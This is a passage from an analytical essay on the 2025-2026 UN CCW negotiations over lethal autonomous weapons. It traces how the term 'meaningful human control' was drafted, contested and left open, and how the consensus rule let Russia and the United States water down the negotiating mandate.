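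The list had also become shorter. The chair's suggestions no longer mentioned the number of engagements, and the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted it back. Without that item, an army could limit a weapon to a small area and half an hour and still let it strike forty times. The ICRC also asked the group to restore an earlier restriction to targets that are military by nature. It conceded that the list set no maximum area or time, so even a complete list would not have settled the most practical question of how much of each to allow.

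### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

An earlier version of the rolling text called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. This wording disappeared from the text twice. The chair cut it from the December 2025 draft, Human Rights Watch asked for it back, and the chair had restored it by the final session.

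Pakistan gave the best account of why the words matter. Before an attack, a commander has to judge whether it will be lawful, and she can do so only if she can anticipate what the weapon will do (predictability). Her judgement is useful only if the weapon consistently behaves as she anticipated (reliability). After a strike on the wrong target, investigators need to reconstruct what the system did and why, which they can do only if engineers have built in traceability and explainability. Pakistan called the four concepts the "load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability.

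Russia replied that it still did not understand exactly what the words meant or how to apply them in practice. It offered to work on definitions but found it problematic to accept the words without them. The request was reasonable, but it was also convenient for Russia because it came two days before the deadline.

The chair had tried to meet such concerns by removing "adequate" as ambiguous. In the terms used earlier, the word is vague rather than ambiguous, and deleting it does not settle how predictable a weapon must be. No weapon is perfectly predictable, and the phrase "adequately predictable" at least makes clear that somebody must decide how much is enough. If a rule says only "predictable", either that decision is hidden or the standard is one that no army can meet. The deletion may even have made the clause harder for sceptical governments to accept.

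On 3 September he similarly replaced "substantially" with "material" because he thought the old word held "unhelpful ambiguity". The December draft had used "significantly" for changes that a system may not make to its own mission. Lawyers have more practice with "material", but an engineer can't tell from the word whether extending a search by two kilometres counts as a material change.

That afternoon Peru was still praising the draft's requirements on reliability, predictability and traceability, while Chile complained that explainability no longer had equal standing with the other three. By the time the group adopted its report the next night, all four words were gone. By the chair's account, they were replaced by a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances. He had already weakened an earlier version of this requirement,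 which required states to ensure understanding, on the grounds that understanding "is difficult to ensure".

### What the adopted report kept and dropped

The report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is dated 4 September. That evening the chair suspended the meeting and "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets delegates work past a deadline. The delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text, which was not yet available outside the talks.

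The chair summarised its contents for the preparatory committee a week later, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what it lost. Set beside the December 2025 draft, the main changes are these:

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" | Requires control and human judgement |
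| Applicable law | International law, "in particular IHL" | Narrower |
| Unlawful weapons | Prohibits their use | Keeps restrictions on them |
| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Dropped on 3 September |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Dropped |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | Absent | Absent, after returning in between |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References dropped |
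| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | "Must", as each state's obligations require |
| Responsibility and accountability | Humans remain accountable | Keeps measures on both |

It is not entirely clear how much narrower the applicable law became. Human Rights Watch describes the text as limited to international humanitarian law, but the chair described the requirement of control as ensuring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The United Kingdom had argued earlier in the week that a similar phrase would cover all the relevant obligations. Bangladesh had wanted a broader reference so that nobody could leave out human rights law or international criminal law.

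On 26 September the Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had removed safeguards from the text on the last day. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says the newspaper drew on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. The newspaper described a closed meeting with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. It reported that the two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and that the changes came too fast for smaller delegations to follow. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) also summarises the report.

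Other evidence supports most of this account. Peru's remarks show that predictability and reliability were still in the draft on the afternoon of 3 September, so the group must have cut them in the last day and a half. Human Rights Watch confirms that both terms and the reference to ethics are gone, and names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. Austria complained to the preparatory committee about "partly fundamental changes" that "a few delegations" had introduced at the last minute.

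The claim that the negotiators deleted a human review of targets before a strike is harder to match to the text. The December 2025 draft contained no such rule, and could hardly have done so, because it described autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. The nearest equivalent was a clause on human assessment of legal obligations, "in particular" concerning the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Cutting a version of that clause would be a loss, but it did not require a person to look at each target. Human Rights Watch doesn't mention such a deletion, and the adopted report still requires control and human judgement.

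Some of the weakening happened earlier or in the open, rather than behind closed doors on the final day. By December 2025, the text no longer included the prohibition on using weapons without context-appropriate human judgement and control, and the chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing in an open meeting.

### An agreed description of the weapons

Negotiators seemed to have more success describing the weapons than saying how people should control them. Paragraph 25 of the adopted report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable" of identifying, selecting and engaging a target with lethal results without a human operator intervening. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic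 breakthrough, but argues that the description leaves key questions unresolved and that they will probably return in any future negotiations.

His first example is the phrase "operating together". The November 2024 draft referred to an "integrated combination", which Article 36 feared might imply that all the parts had to be in one physical unit. The December 2025 draft used "functionally integrated" instead. Sari takes this to mean that a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon could not work without it. A military weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so on that reading the station was not part of the weapon system.

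The chair told delegates that "operating together" meant the same thing but avoided terms that they understood differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. Engineers design a launcher to work with its missile, but components can operate together much more loosely. In a modern network, a drone's camera might spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere might classify it, and the closest launcher might fire. An hour later, different sensors and a different launcher may do the same job. Under the new wording, the combination that counts as the weapon changes with the circumstances, and it may be impossible to identify in advance.

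According to another United Nations transcript, Israel had told the group that "functionally integrated" was ambiguous and potentially too broad, and that wording about components that "operate together" addressed several of its concerns. However, a lawyer reading the new wording finds that it may be broader than the old.

The word "capable" widens the description further. Sari notes that a literal reading could cover individual sensors and computers simply because they can help choose and engage a target. Their owners might then have to put them through the legal review required for new weapons, although they are not weapons themselves. He doesn't think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but it is unclear whether the negotiators intended it.

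Some of what they intended exists only in remarks the chair made for the record on the last evening. He explained that a system qualifies by its capability, not its purpose or main function, and that the group had considered proposals based on purpose or function and declined to adopt them. A naval gun with an automatic mode would therefore seem to qualify even if its crew always chose the targets by hand. He also explained that a person's choice of a "specific group of targets" takes a system outside the description only if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the group themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category within which the system picks its own targets doesn't count.

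If the officer in the two-radar example has examined both radars and sends the munition after that pair, she can argue that she chose a specific group and that the munition isn't an autonomous weapon. If she has only told it to look for a type of radar signal, it is an autonomous weapon. Roff and Moyes had drawn a similar distinction, between an attack and a general category of objects, but they used it to decide what a commander must judge. The chair used his to decide which weapons the rules cover.

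Turkey stated for the record that it regards paragraph 25 as descriptive and open to future understandings, which the paragraph allows. Two governments could therefore accept the same sentence about control and human judgement but apply it to different weapons.

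## Why states and campaigners left the term open

Campaigners deliberately left "meaningful human control" undefined, and said so at the time. Governments' motives are harder to establish. The United States preferred a different open-ended term, while China rejected the phrase as vague. Russia and Israel thought existing law was enough.

### A phrase to start a negotiation

Article 36 wanted states to define the term. In 2016 it described its phrase as "a space for discussion and negotiation", in which "meaningful" mainly signalled that somebody still had to work out what kind of control was necessary. It thought that critics who focused on the word's vagueness had missed the point, and suspected that some diplomats disliked the phrase because states had not invented it.

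Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* that the term's particulars had stayed open "so as to foster conversation and agreement", and that it was now time to supply the content.

Roff was blunter in 2024, when she recalled in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that Moyes had privately called the phrase a "political concept", meant to get states to discuss a binding prohibition. This is one co-author's memory of private remarks, and she was criticising what the debate had become, but it is consistent with what Article 36 published. Article 36 was also a founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so governments that opposed a ban had reason to be wary of the phrase even if it specified little.

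An open phrase also made it easier to count governments as allies. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch acknowledged that some states spoke of control and others of judgement or intervention, but she saw a basic consensus that humans must keep control over the use of force (Digital Watch, *Meaningful human control of weapons systems*). Argentina asked for "significant human control", according to an overview of national positions by Stop Killer Robots (2024). Docherty did not describe this as coalition building, but a narrower definition would probably have excluded some of these governments.

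Supporters also had a more technical reason. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay for the European Society of International Law, points out that focusing on human control avoids the dispute about where automation ends and autonomy begins. Diplomats don't have to decide whether a landmine is "autonomous" before asking what a person controlled when it exploded.

### Room for weapons that armed forces want

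The United States preferred an open word, and its policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the expert group, it called "appropriate" a "flexible term" because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and battlefield. It cited defences such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner. It expected autonomy to be more appropriate than manual control in more situations as engineers improved such functions.

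According to the paper, the requirement reflected "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make" decisions about targeting. This is strong evidence that a government chose flexible wording partly to keep a military option.

The United States also complained that "human control" was open to "divergent interpretations", though the same is true of "appropriate". "Appropriate" comes from a Pentagon directive, so American officials decide what it requires of an American weapon. This is delegation in the sense used earlier, with the Pentagon delegating the decision to itself. Under an international standard of meaningful control, however, other governments could dispute that decision.

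But "judgement" also differs in meaning from "control". The paper argued that an operator who reflexively approves every strike a computer recommends may have full control over the weapon while exercising hardly any judgement. Taking control away from a person can also serve that person's intentions. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

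Other governments wanted to protect particular weapons or uses. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September, Turkey argued that weapons need some autonomy to defend themselves or finish a mission when an enemy jams their communications. Russia (2018) proposed that existing highly autonomous systems should not count as lethal autonomous weapons. Russia's Foreign Ministry has also argued that such weapons can be far more effective than human operators and less prone to error.

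Governments also argued for flexibility because future technology was uncertain. The United States warned that technical progress could soon make any agreed standard obsolete. A weapon that would be indiscriminate if built today might, with better technology, harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. The United States therefore wanted states to share practices and review their own weapons, without setting new international standards.

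Article 36 drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Because nobody can list future weapons, it wanted states to describe the human role and then judge each new weapon against that description.

The American argument is fairly strong against fixed numbers, such as a maximum search time of 30 minutes, but weaker against requirements about what people must understand or be able to do. The Pentagon put several of these requirements in its own 2012 directive, including that trained operators can readily understand a weapon's interface. It was still recommending them as good practice in 2018, so six years of technical change had evidently not made them obsolete.

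### Existing law as a sufficient answer

A government that thinks existing law is adequate has little reason to define a new term. The United States argued in 2018 that control can help an army follow the law but "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". It noted that earlier weapons treaties contain no general standard for how people should control weapons. In the United Nations debate in 2026, its delegation said that control and human judgement "should not be legal rules or standards".

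Russia called existing regulation "sufficient" in 2021 and repeated in 2024 that the law does not need adapting to these weapons. Israel wrote in 2024 that humanitarian law provides a sufficient framework "for any future use" of them in armed conflict. It reasoned that judging a weapon's legality requires considering where an army means to use it and what people contribute, as well as its capabilities.

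India was less categorical. In the United Nations debate, it accepted that complying with the law requires control and human judgement. But it saw the measures in the draft as aids to compliance, and held that a state might adopt one or two of them. It also pointed out that an army cannot always deactivate a weapon in time. India was therefore willing to accept the phrase as long as the measures attached to it remained optional.

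A government that believes existing law is enough has a reason to reject a new term rather than leave it undefined. If other delegations insist on a term, that government will want one that adds no duties. This is an inference about motives, but it fits Russia's position that each state should choose its own methods of control. *No New Rules Needed*, an analysis published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, reports that Russia has repeatedly called attempts to define a single international standard inappropriate.

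Russia has nevertheless asked for definitions, complaining in 2024 that the lack of an agreed definition of the weapons complicated the talks. A state can consistently want a common definition of the weapons and national discretion over control. The combination also suits a government that wants to delay, since delegates can argue about the definition for years while each state keeps its discretion. Russia's public statements do not show how far it intended that delay.

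### China's narrow definition

China objected early to open wording. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), it asked for a strict definition of the human role and said that "vague concepts" such as human judgement or meaningful human control could not replace such a definition. It also doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, and supported a binding protocol modelled on the one against blinding lasers.

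By April 2018 China had a much more precise definition of the weapon. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quoted five characteristics from its new position paper. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) listed them again as the marks of an "unacceptable" system:

- Lethality: it carries enough of a payload to kill.
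- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

China suggested that states could ban systems with all five characteristics. An army could escape such a ban by fitting an off switch or by keeping the weapon from learning during a mission. Since humanitarian law already forbids weapons that kill regardless of target, the ban would add very little. Few commanders would want such a weapon anyway, as it might kill their own troops.

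China also described "acceptable" systems as ones that remain under human control, can be suspended at any time, and comply with humanitarian law. Many weapons would fit neither description. The officer's loitering munition, for example, is not "acceptable" once the enemy has jammed her radio, because she can no longer suspend it. But it isn't "unacceptable" either, because it attacks only one type of radar. In the paper, China proposed national regulation for acceptable systems but did not explain what should happen to a weapon in between.

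Kania suspected that China had chosen its definition to avoid constraining itself. On the day its delegation called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, its air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms. The Chinese military's own dictionary defined an "artificially intelligent weapon" much more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. She suggested that China might want to appear to support a ban and put pressure on the United States while remaining free to develop such weapons.

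China stated part of this itself in 2022, when it wrote that general prohibitions "may undermine the legitimate defense capabilities of countries". The wish to embarrass Washington is Kania's inference. China's five criteria are unusually specific, so her term "strategic ambiguity" fits only its support for a ban that would cover almost nothing.

### Different readings of "control and human judgement"

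For example, Turkey accepted the phrase "control and human judgement" only on its own interpretation on the last evening of the September 2026 session. It said the phrase did not create a new legal standard and, according to the United Nations transcript, described the whole text as a "technical reference". It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument, and asked for its statement to go into the record.

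Turkey had explained the legal reasoning three days earlier, in the United Nations debate of 1 September. A rule of customary law binds states without a treaty, but it requires consistent practice by states and a belief among them that the law demands that practice. Turkey said it fully agreed with human control over the use of force as a matter of policy, but it did not think such control had become customary law. On this reading, a government can support human control without being legally required to exercise more of it than the existing rules on attacks demand.

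Several other governments explained what they wanted the phrase to mean, or what they would not let it mean, in the same debate.

| Government | Position on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Automated limits built into a weapon can be a form of control |
| Peru | People must exercise the control, not the system itself |
| Czechia | People may exercise judgement during legal review, testing and preparation, as well as before a strike |
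| Austria | One authorisation beforehand is not enough, because circumstances may change |
| Russia | People must exercise control, by methods each state chooses |

Neither Czechia nor Austria blocked the report, but the differences between them would matter to the officer with the loitering munition. Under the Czech reading, she may have exercised enough judgement when she studied the square, chose the target type and set the time limit. Austria would want to know how anyone could reassess the attack if a radar moved into the village.

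Some delegations would not accept just any compromise. Sweden pointed out that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was already a concession by states that wanted "meaningful human control". Egypt warned that it would be better to admit the work was unfinished than to end with "language that has been emptied of the substance".

### Three theories of open language

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording they leave open on purpose so that parties who disagree can all accept it. In 1967, for example, the UN Security Council called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel could take this to mean some of the territories, and Arab governments all of them.

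Negotiators using constructive ambiguity would be expected to know where they disagree, choose words that cover both positions, and put their own readings on record. The September 2026 talks fit this description well. The chair told delegates he knew they disagreed about whether the listed measures were meant to ensure control or to comply with the law, and that his draft linked the measures to both. He had also deliberately avoided verbs such as "must" and "should", according to the United Nations transcript.

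The theory of constructive ambiguity fits the earlier phrase, "meaningful human control", poorly. Ambiguity can be constructive in the diplomatic sense only if the parties accept the wording, and the expert group never adopted this phrase. Its openness gave opponents a reason to refuse it. Crootof quotes the chair's report of the 2015 meeting, in which several states found the concept "too vague, subjective and unclear". China made the same complaint the following year.

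The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a different account in a 1995 article on what he called incompletely theorised agreements. People can often agree on a result without agreeing on the reasons for it. Three judges may all think that a tenant should win her case, one because of the wording of the lease, another because it is fair and the third because of the effect on rents. He also noted the reverse, where people share a general principle, such as that murder is wrong, but disagree about a particular case, such as abortion. He was mainly interested in the first kind of agreement, which lets people with different philosophies settle a practical question.

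"Meaningful human control" is an agreement on a general principle, and Sunstein's argument suggests that diplomats might do better to agree on specific cases. The fire button supports this. When a person presses it reflexively, Article 36 thinks she lacks control, while the United States thinks she exercises little judgement. They could agree to restrict the practice without settling which description is right. Roff even argued in December 2016 that the American phrase and the campaigners' phrase meant essentially the same thing, as she recalled in her Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay.

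However, governments also disagreed about concrete proposals. In the United Nations debate, Egypt valued a limit on the number of engagements as one of the few safeguards that anyone could count and verify. Czechia replied that defending against many incoming missiles may require many engagements within a very short time. Turkey thought such a limit made little sense for several platforms operating together. A limit for attacks on land, with an exception for missile defence, might have satisfied Czechia, but probably not the governments that regarded every measure as optional. Specific proposals can help people agree on a rule when they disagree only about the reasons for it, but they help much less when some people don't want a rule.

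In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. People use these terms as praise, but each concept has several parts that people can reasonably rank differently. Two people may both value democracy while one stresses majority rule and the other equal participation. Gallie expected these arguments to continue even among well-informed and sincere people, because no neutral definition could settle them.

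Part of this applies to "meaningful human control". The six standards applied to the officer's munition give different weight to her knowledge, her ability to intervene and her responsibility. No dictionary definition could settle for everyone which of these matters most, and new weapons will keep raising new cases.

But Gallie also required that the rivals all claim to be carrying on the same original achievement, or exemplar. "Meaningful human control" has no such exemplar. The rivals also do not compete for the phrase. People who argue about democracy want their own system to count as democratic, whereas China and the United States rejected "meaningful human control" and Human Rights Watch was prepared to do without it.

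The word "control" by itself is a better candidate for what Gallie called an essentially contested concept. The United States claimed in 2018 that smart weapons had increased people's control over the use of force, because commanders can set when, where and how a weapon strikes. Article 36 fears that growing autonomy will reduce that control. Each presents its own approach as a way to give people more control. If Gallie is right about such concepts, the argument can last even if nobody is vague on purpose.

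### How much of the vagueness was deliberate

Campaigners explained why they had left their phrase open, as did the United States for "appropriate" and the chair for the wording drafted in September 2026. These explanations are the best direct evidence that the openness was deliberate. For most other governments, we can only infer that it was.

Disagreement alone could have produced much of the same record, even if nobody wanted the term to be vague. If one group of governments wanted a person to supervise every attack and another wanted commanders to be able to launch a weapon and leave, each might write clear drafts and reject the other's. After ten years there would still be no agreed definition.

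The two explanations suggest different behaviour. Governments that want a term to stay vague would probably resist attempts to clarify it, while governments that merely disagree about its meaning would probably offer clarifications of their own. Governments made many such offers. China proposed its five criteria. Ireland wrote a paragraph to prevent a single decision made before activation from "standing in for human judgment indefinitely", in the words of the United Nations transcript. At the same meeting, India asked what separates a substantial change to a weapon's mission from an insubstantial one.

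The United States also asked for clarity that morning. Its delegation argued that control and human judgement had no legal status, so the group needed a "shared understanding" of how it was using the terms. It disliked "context-appropriate" but offered to spell out what the phrase was meant to cover, including the operational context, human capabilities and limitations, and the weapon's characteristics. Washington wanted to make clear that the terms created no new duty while staying flexible about what an army must do, so it does not seem to have simply wanted everything vague.

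A government can propose a definition knowing that others will refuse it, so such offers don't prove sincerity. But disagreement explains the failure to define human control up to 2024 at least as well as a shared plan to keep it vague does. Israel's 2019 statement, *CCW GGE on Emerging Technologies*, listed the level of human judgement and the terminology for it among the unresolved differences of opinion.

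The evidence that ambiguity was deliberate is stronger for the phrase adopted in September 2026, but still mixed. The chair defended the new word order as a way to remove ambiguity, while New Zealand thought it risked creating some. The chair may have wanted a clear text and settled for one that everyone could accept.

### Whether an open term was worth it

Crootof makes the best case for imprecision. States often find it easier to accept a broad principle first and argue about its content later. For example, they agreed that everyone has a right to life although they disagreed about abortion and capital punishment. An open principle can also rule out extreme uses of a new technology while leaving room for uses that nobody has thought of yet.

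The law on weapons already relies partly on open terms. It forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or that cause unnecessary suffering, and both rules leave considerable room for dispute about which weapons are unlawful. Crootof gives the example of anti-personnel landmines, which campaigners considered inherently indiscriminate. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, are not inherently unlawful. Crootof expected "meaningful human control" to gain a clearer meaning in a similar way, as states applied it in their legal reviews of new weapons.

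This hope is reasonable for a rule that states have adopted and that somebody interprets consistently. In 2016, however, China pointed out that legal reviews differ between states and that their conclusions aren't binding. Countries could review the same munition and reach different conclusions about control. The landmine example is not very encouraging either. Practice never settled what "indiscriminate" meant for mines, so governments that wanted a clear answer had to turn to a separate treaty in 1997.

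An open term can also make agreement look deeper than it is. Crootof imagines three states that all endorse meaningful human control. One requires a person to approve each action, another requires only that a person can veto it, and the third thinks the original programming is enough. Because hardly anyone opposed the principle in its early years, some people concluded that it was already customary law. Turkey and the United States rejected this conclusion in 2026. Their objection has some force, since support for a phrase is weak evidence of a legal duty if the supporters have not agreed on what it requires.

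Roff, who helped develop the concept, complained of "sliding goal posts" in her essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law and had seen little clarity emerge from a decade of work. A 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists goes further, attributing a major part of states' failure to adopt common measures to their reliance on the phrase.

That criticism is fair to the extent that campaigners expected discussion to produce a definition. The discussion did bring many governments together. Reaching Critical Will reported that in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the rolling text, despite the dispute over its central phrase. But leaving the phrase open gave governments that wanted to keep their freedom of action no reason to accept a stricter definition later.

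## Whether the open term or the consensus rule caused the stalemate

More than a decade of talks has produced no treaty, and there are two main explanations. One is that states could not write rules about human control because they never agreed on what it meant. The other is that a few governments oppose any binding rules and can block them under the consensus rule, so even a perfect definition would not have produced a treaty.

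The two explanations predict different behaviour when states decide whether to negotiate. If the undefined term was the obstacle, delegates should have argued about the meaning of control, and governments that had complained about vagueness should have welcomed negotiations as a chance to fix it. If a few governments were simply blocking, they should have objected to negotiating at all. States faced that decision at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026.

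### How a single objection works

Any objection stops a CCW text, so delegates have to settle every disputed word before they can adopt the text. A delegation that dislikes a word can have it put in square brackets, often next to an alternative, to mark it as disputed. The brackets stay until every delegation accepts one version. The consensus rule therefore favours governments that would be content with no decision, because they can wait while the others offer compromises.

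Procedural decisions, including the agenda, also require consensus. The day before the conference opened, Løvold reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) that diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations speak. The dispute over observers' rights then disrupted the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Losing a day of a five-day conference mainly hurts the governments that need a decision by the end.

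The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, and without consensus on a new one the talks would have ended. Supporters of a treaty therefore had to choose between a weak mandate and none. Opponents also had a reason to keep the talks going, because if they ended, supporters could start again in a forum where no state has a veto. That may be why Russia and the United States accepted any mandate at all.

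Blocking also hurts a government politically, but it can avoid most of the harm if another government objects first. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, told Newsweek that about a dozen states oppose a binding instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Once Russia had objected to a word, the others could stay silent, so an account of who objected is a poor guide to which other states would have objected if Russia had not.

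### From "protocol" to "instrument"

The conference began with two proposals for a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, proposed a draft by 2028, with only five more days of negotiations than the seven countries wanted (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

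The United States made a very different proposal, for five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to Foulkes (2026), reporting for NPR.

Delegates did most of the drafting behind closed doors. The most detailed account is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, which appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty. It gives this sequence:

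| Stage | What the expert group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's proposal, 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | [Negotiate] or [consider and formulate] | A [protocol] or [instrument or instruments] |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
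| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

Established outlets confirm the beginning and the end of this sequence. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the seven-state proposal and the final agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Jurist, which links to the conference's draft final document, reports a mandate for 2027 and 2028 that postpones the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. Foulkes reports that the negotiators emerged at 4:30. The evidence for the drafts in between, and for the reasons behind each change, comes mainly from Løvold's account.

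Thursday's bracketed alternative, "consider and formulate", came from the 2023 mandate. Accepting it would have given the group the same task for another two years.

Delegates also argued about what a protocol would be for. By Thursday the draft included a heavily qualified sentence suggesting that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary". A protocol that only codified the law would require armies to keep as much human control as the law already does, and governments disagree about how much that is. This was the closest the reported drafting came to addressing what human control means.

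Friday's "framework protocol" puzzled delegates, because the CCW is itself a framework to which states attach protocols. Supporters of a new treaty then gave up one commitment after another, hoping to win over Russia and the United States. By 2:00 on Saturday the text no longer contained a promise of a binding result. Russia still refused it, reportedly because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".

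The second objection is odd, given that the CCW's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". It also directly rejected UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" at the start of the week, as Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) reported.

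Losing "negotiate" may matter less than the headlines suggested, because diplomats also use "elaborate" for writing treaties. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. But that resolution specified a convention, while the Geneva mandate specifies only "an instrument", so the expert group can fulfil it with a non-binding document. Supporters lost more when they gave up "protocol" on Friday night than when Russia removed "negotiate" a few hours later.

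### What the objections were about

Accounts differ on which states were to blame. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia, while Løvold and Jurist name both Russia and the United States. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, excerpts a Swissinfo report that singles out the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate for a binding ban.

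These accounts are compatible. Russia made the last objection, but by then the text no longer promised a binding result. If Russia had given way at 2:00, the conference would have launched negotiations without settling whether the instrument would be binding. The United States may not have accepted a protocol anyway, as its proposal to spend five years on optional guidelines suggests.

Delegates privately suspected Russia of playing a "two-level game", in which negotiators point to constraints at home to win concessions abroad. The head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Whether or not this was true, the other delegates could not persuade someone who said he had no authority to agree.

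Most of this supports the second explanation. The wording that Russia rejected at the end did not specify how much control a person must have. The seven-state proposal contained no specific prohibitions, so it had no definition of control to object to. Russia had complained for years about undefined terms, and a negotiation would have been the place to define them. Russia would also have kept its veto throughout the negotiation, and no state is bound by a protocol it hasn't joined.

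A government might still have reasons to avoid negotiations that it could block later. Blocking a nearly finished treaty is more embarrassing than blocking a mandate, and others can easily take a finished draft to another forum. But both reasons apply to any treaty, however precisely it defines its terms.

Some evidence also supports the first explanation. In March 2026 the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, pointed out how hard it was to secure consensus even on non-binding elements, ThePrint reported. If governments objected only to being bound, a non-binding text should have been fairly easy to agree on. Some governments were probably fighting over the wording because it might later become binding. Others disagreed on substance, such as whether a person must be able to intervene after launch.

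The consensus rule may also have helped to keep the term open. In September 2026 the chair needed words that Russia, the United States and Austria could all accept, and a less specific phrase was easier to accept. In a forum that votes, he could have written a stricter phrase and lost the support of a few governments. So the vague wording of the latest text is partly a result of the stalemate as well as a cause of it.

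### Who supports a treaty

Campaigners and journalists quote very different numbers of supporters, mainly because they are counting different things.

| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 163 states | Votes for a General Assembly resolution on 29 October 2026 |
| 130 states | General support for a binding instrument, expressed at any time since the campaign began monitoring |
| 98 states | Supporting or open to negotiating a binding instrument, halfway through the Review Conference |
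| 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties | Support for negotiating on the basis of the expert group's text |
| 47 states | Support for Brazil's joint statement to that effect in September 2026 |
| About 12 states | Support for the one-year deadline at the Review Conference |

The figures of 130, 76 and 47 come from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Automated Decision Research is the monitoring project of Stop Killer Robots, which also supplied the figure of 98. The project explains that it counts a state if the state has spoken for itself or joined a group statement, so one speech by the African Group can add many names.

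The 70 CCW parties are 55 per cent of the total, which is not an overwhelming majority. Some of the 76 states have never explicitly asked for a binding instrument. The states were also supporting versions of the text from May 2025 to 31 August 2026, before negotiators made the last cuts. A state that was ready to negotiate from the August text might not consider the adopted report a good enough starting point.

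The few states that oppose a binding instrument speak often. Automated Decision Research identified the 26 countries that contributed most often to the expert group's session in March 2026. Eight of them did not support a binding instrument, including Russia, which spoke most often. Thirteen did, and five had not declared a position. Opponents therefore made up almost a third of the most active delegations, compared with roughly a tenth of all CCW parties by the campaign's estimate.

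### The case for the compromise

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", but admitted that people could view it positively or negatively. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called it a significant step forward. Negotiators told Foulkes that it was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still function.

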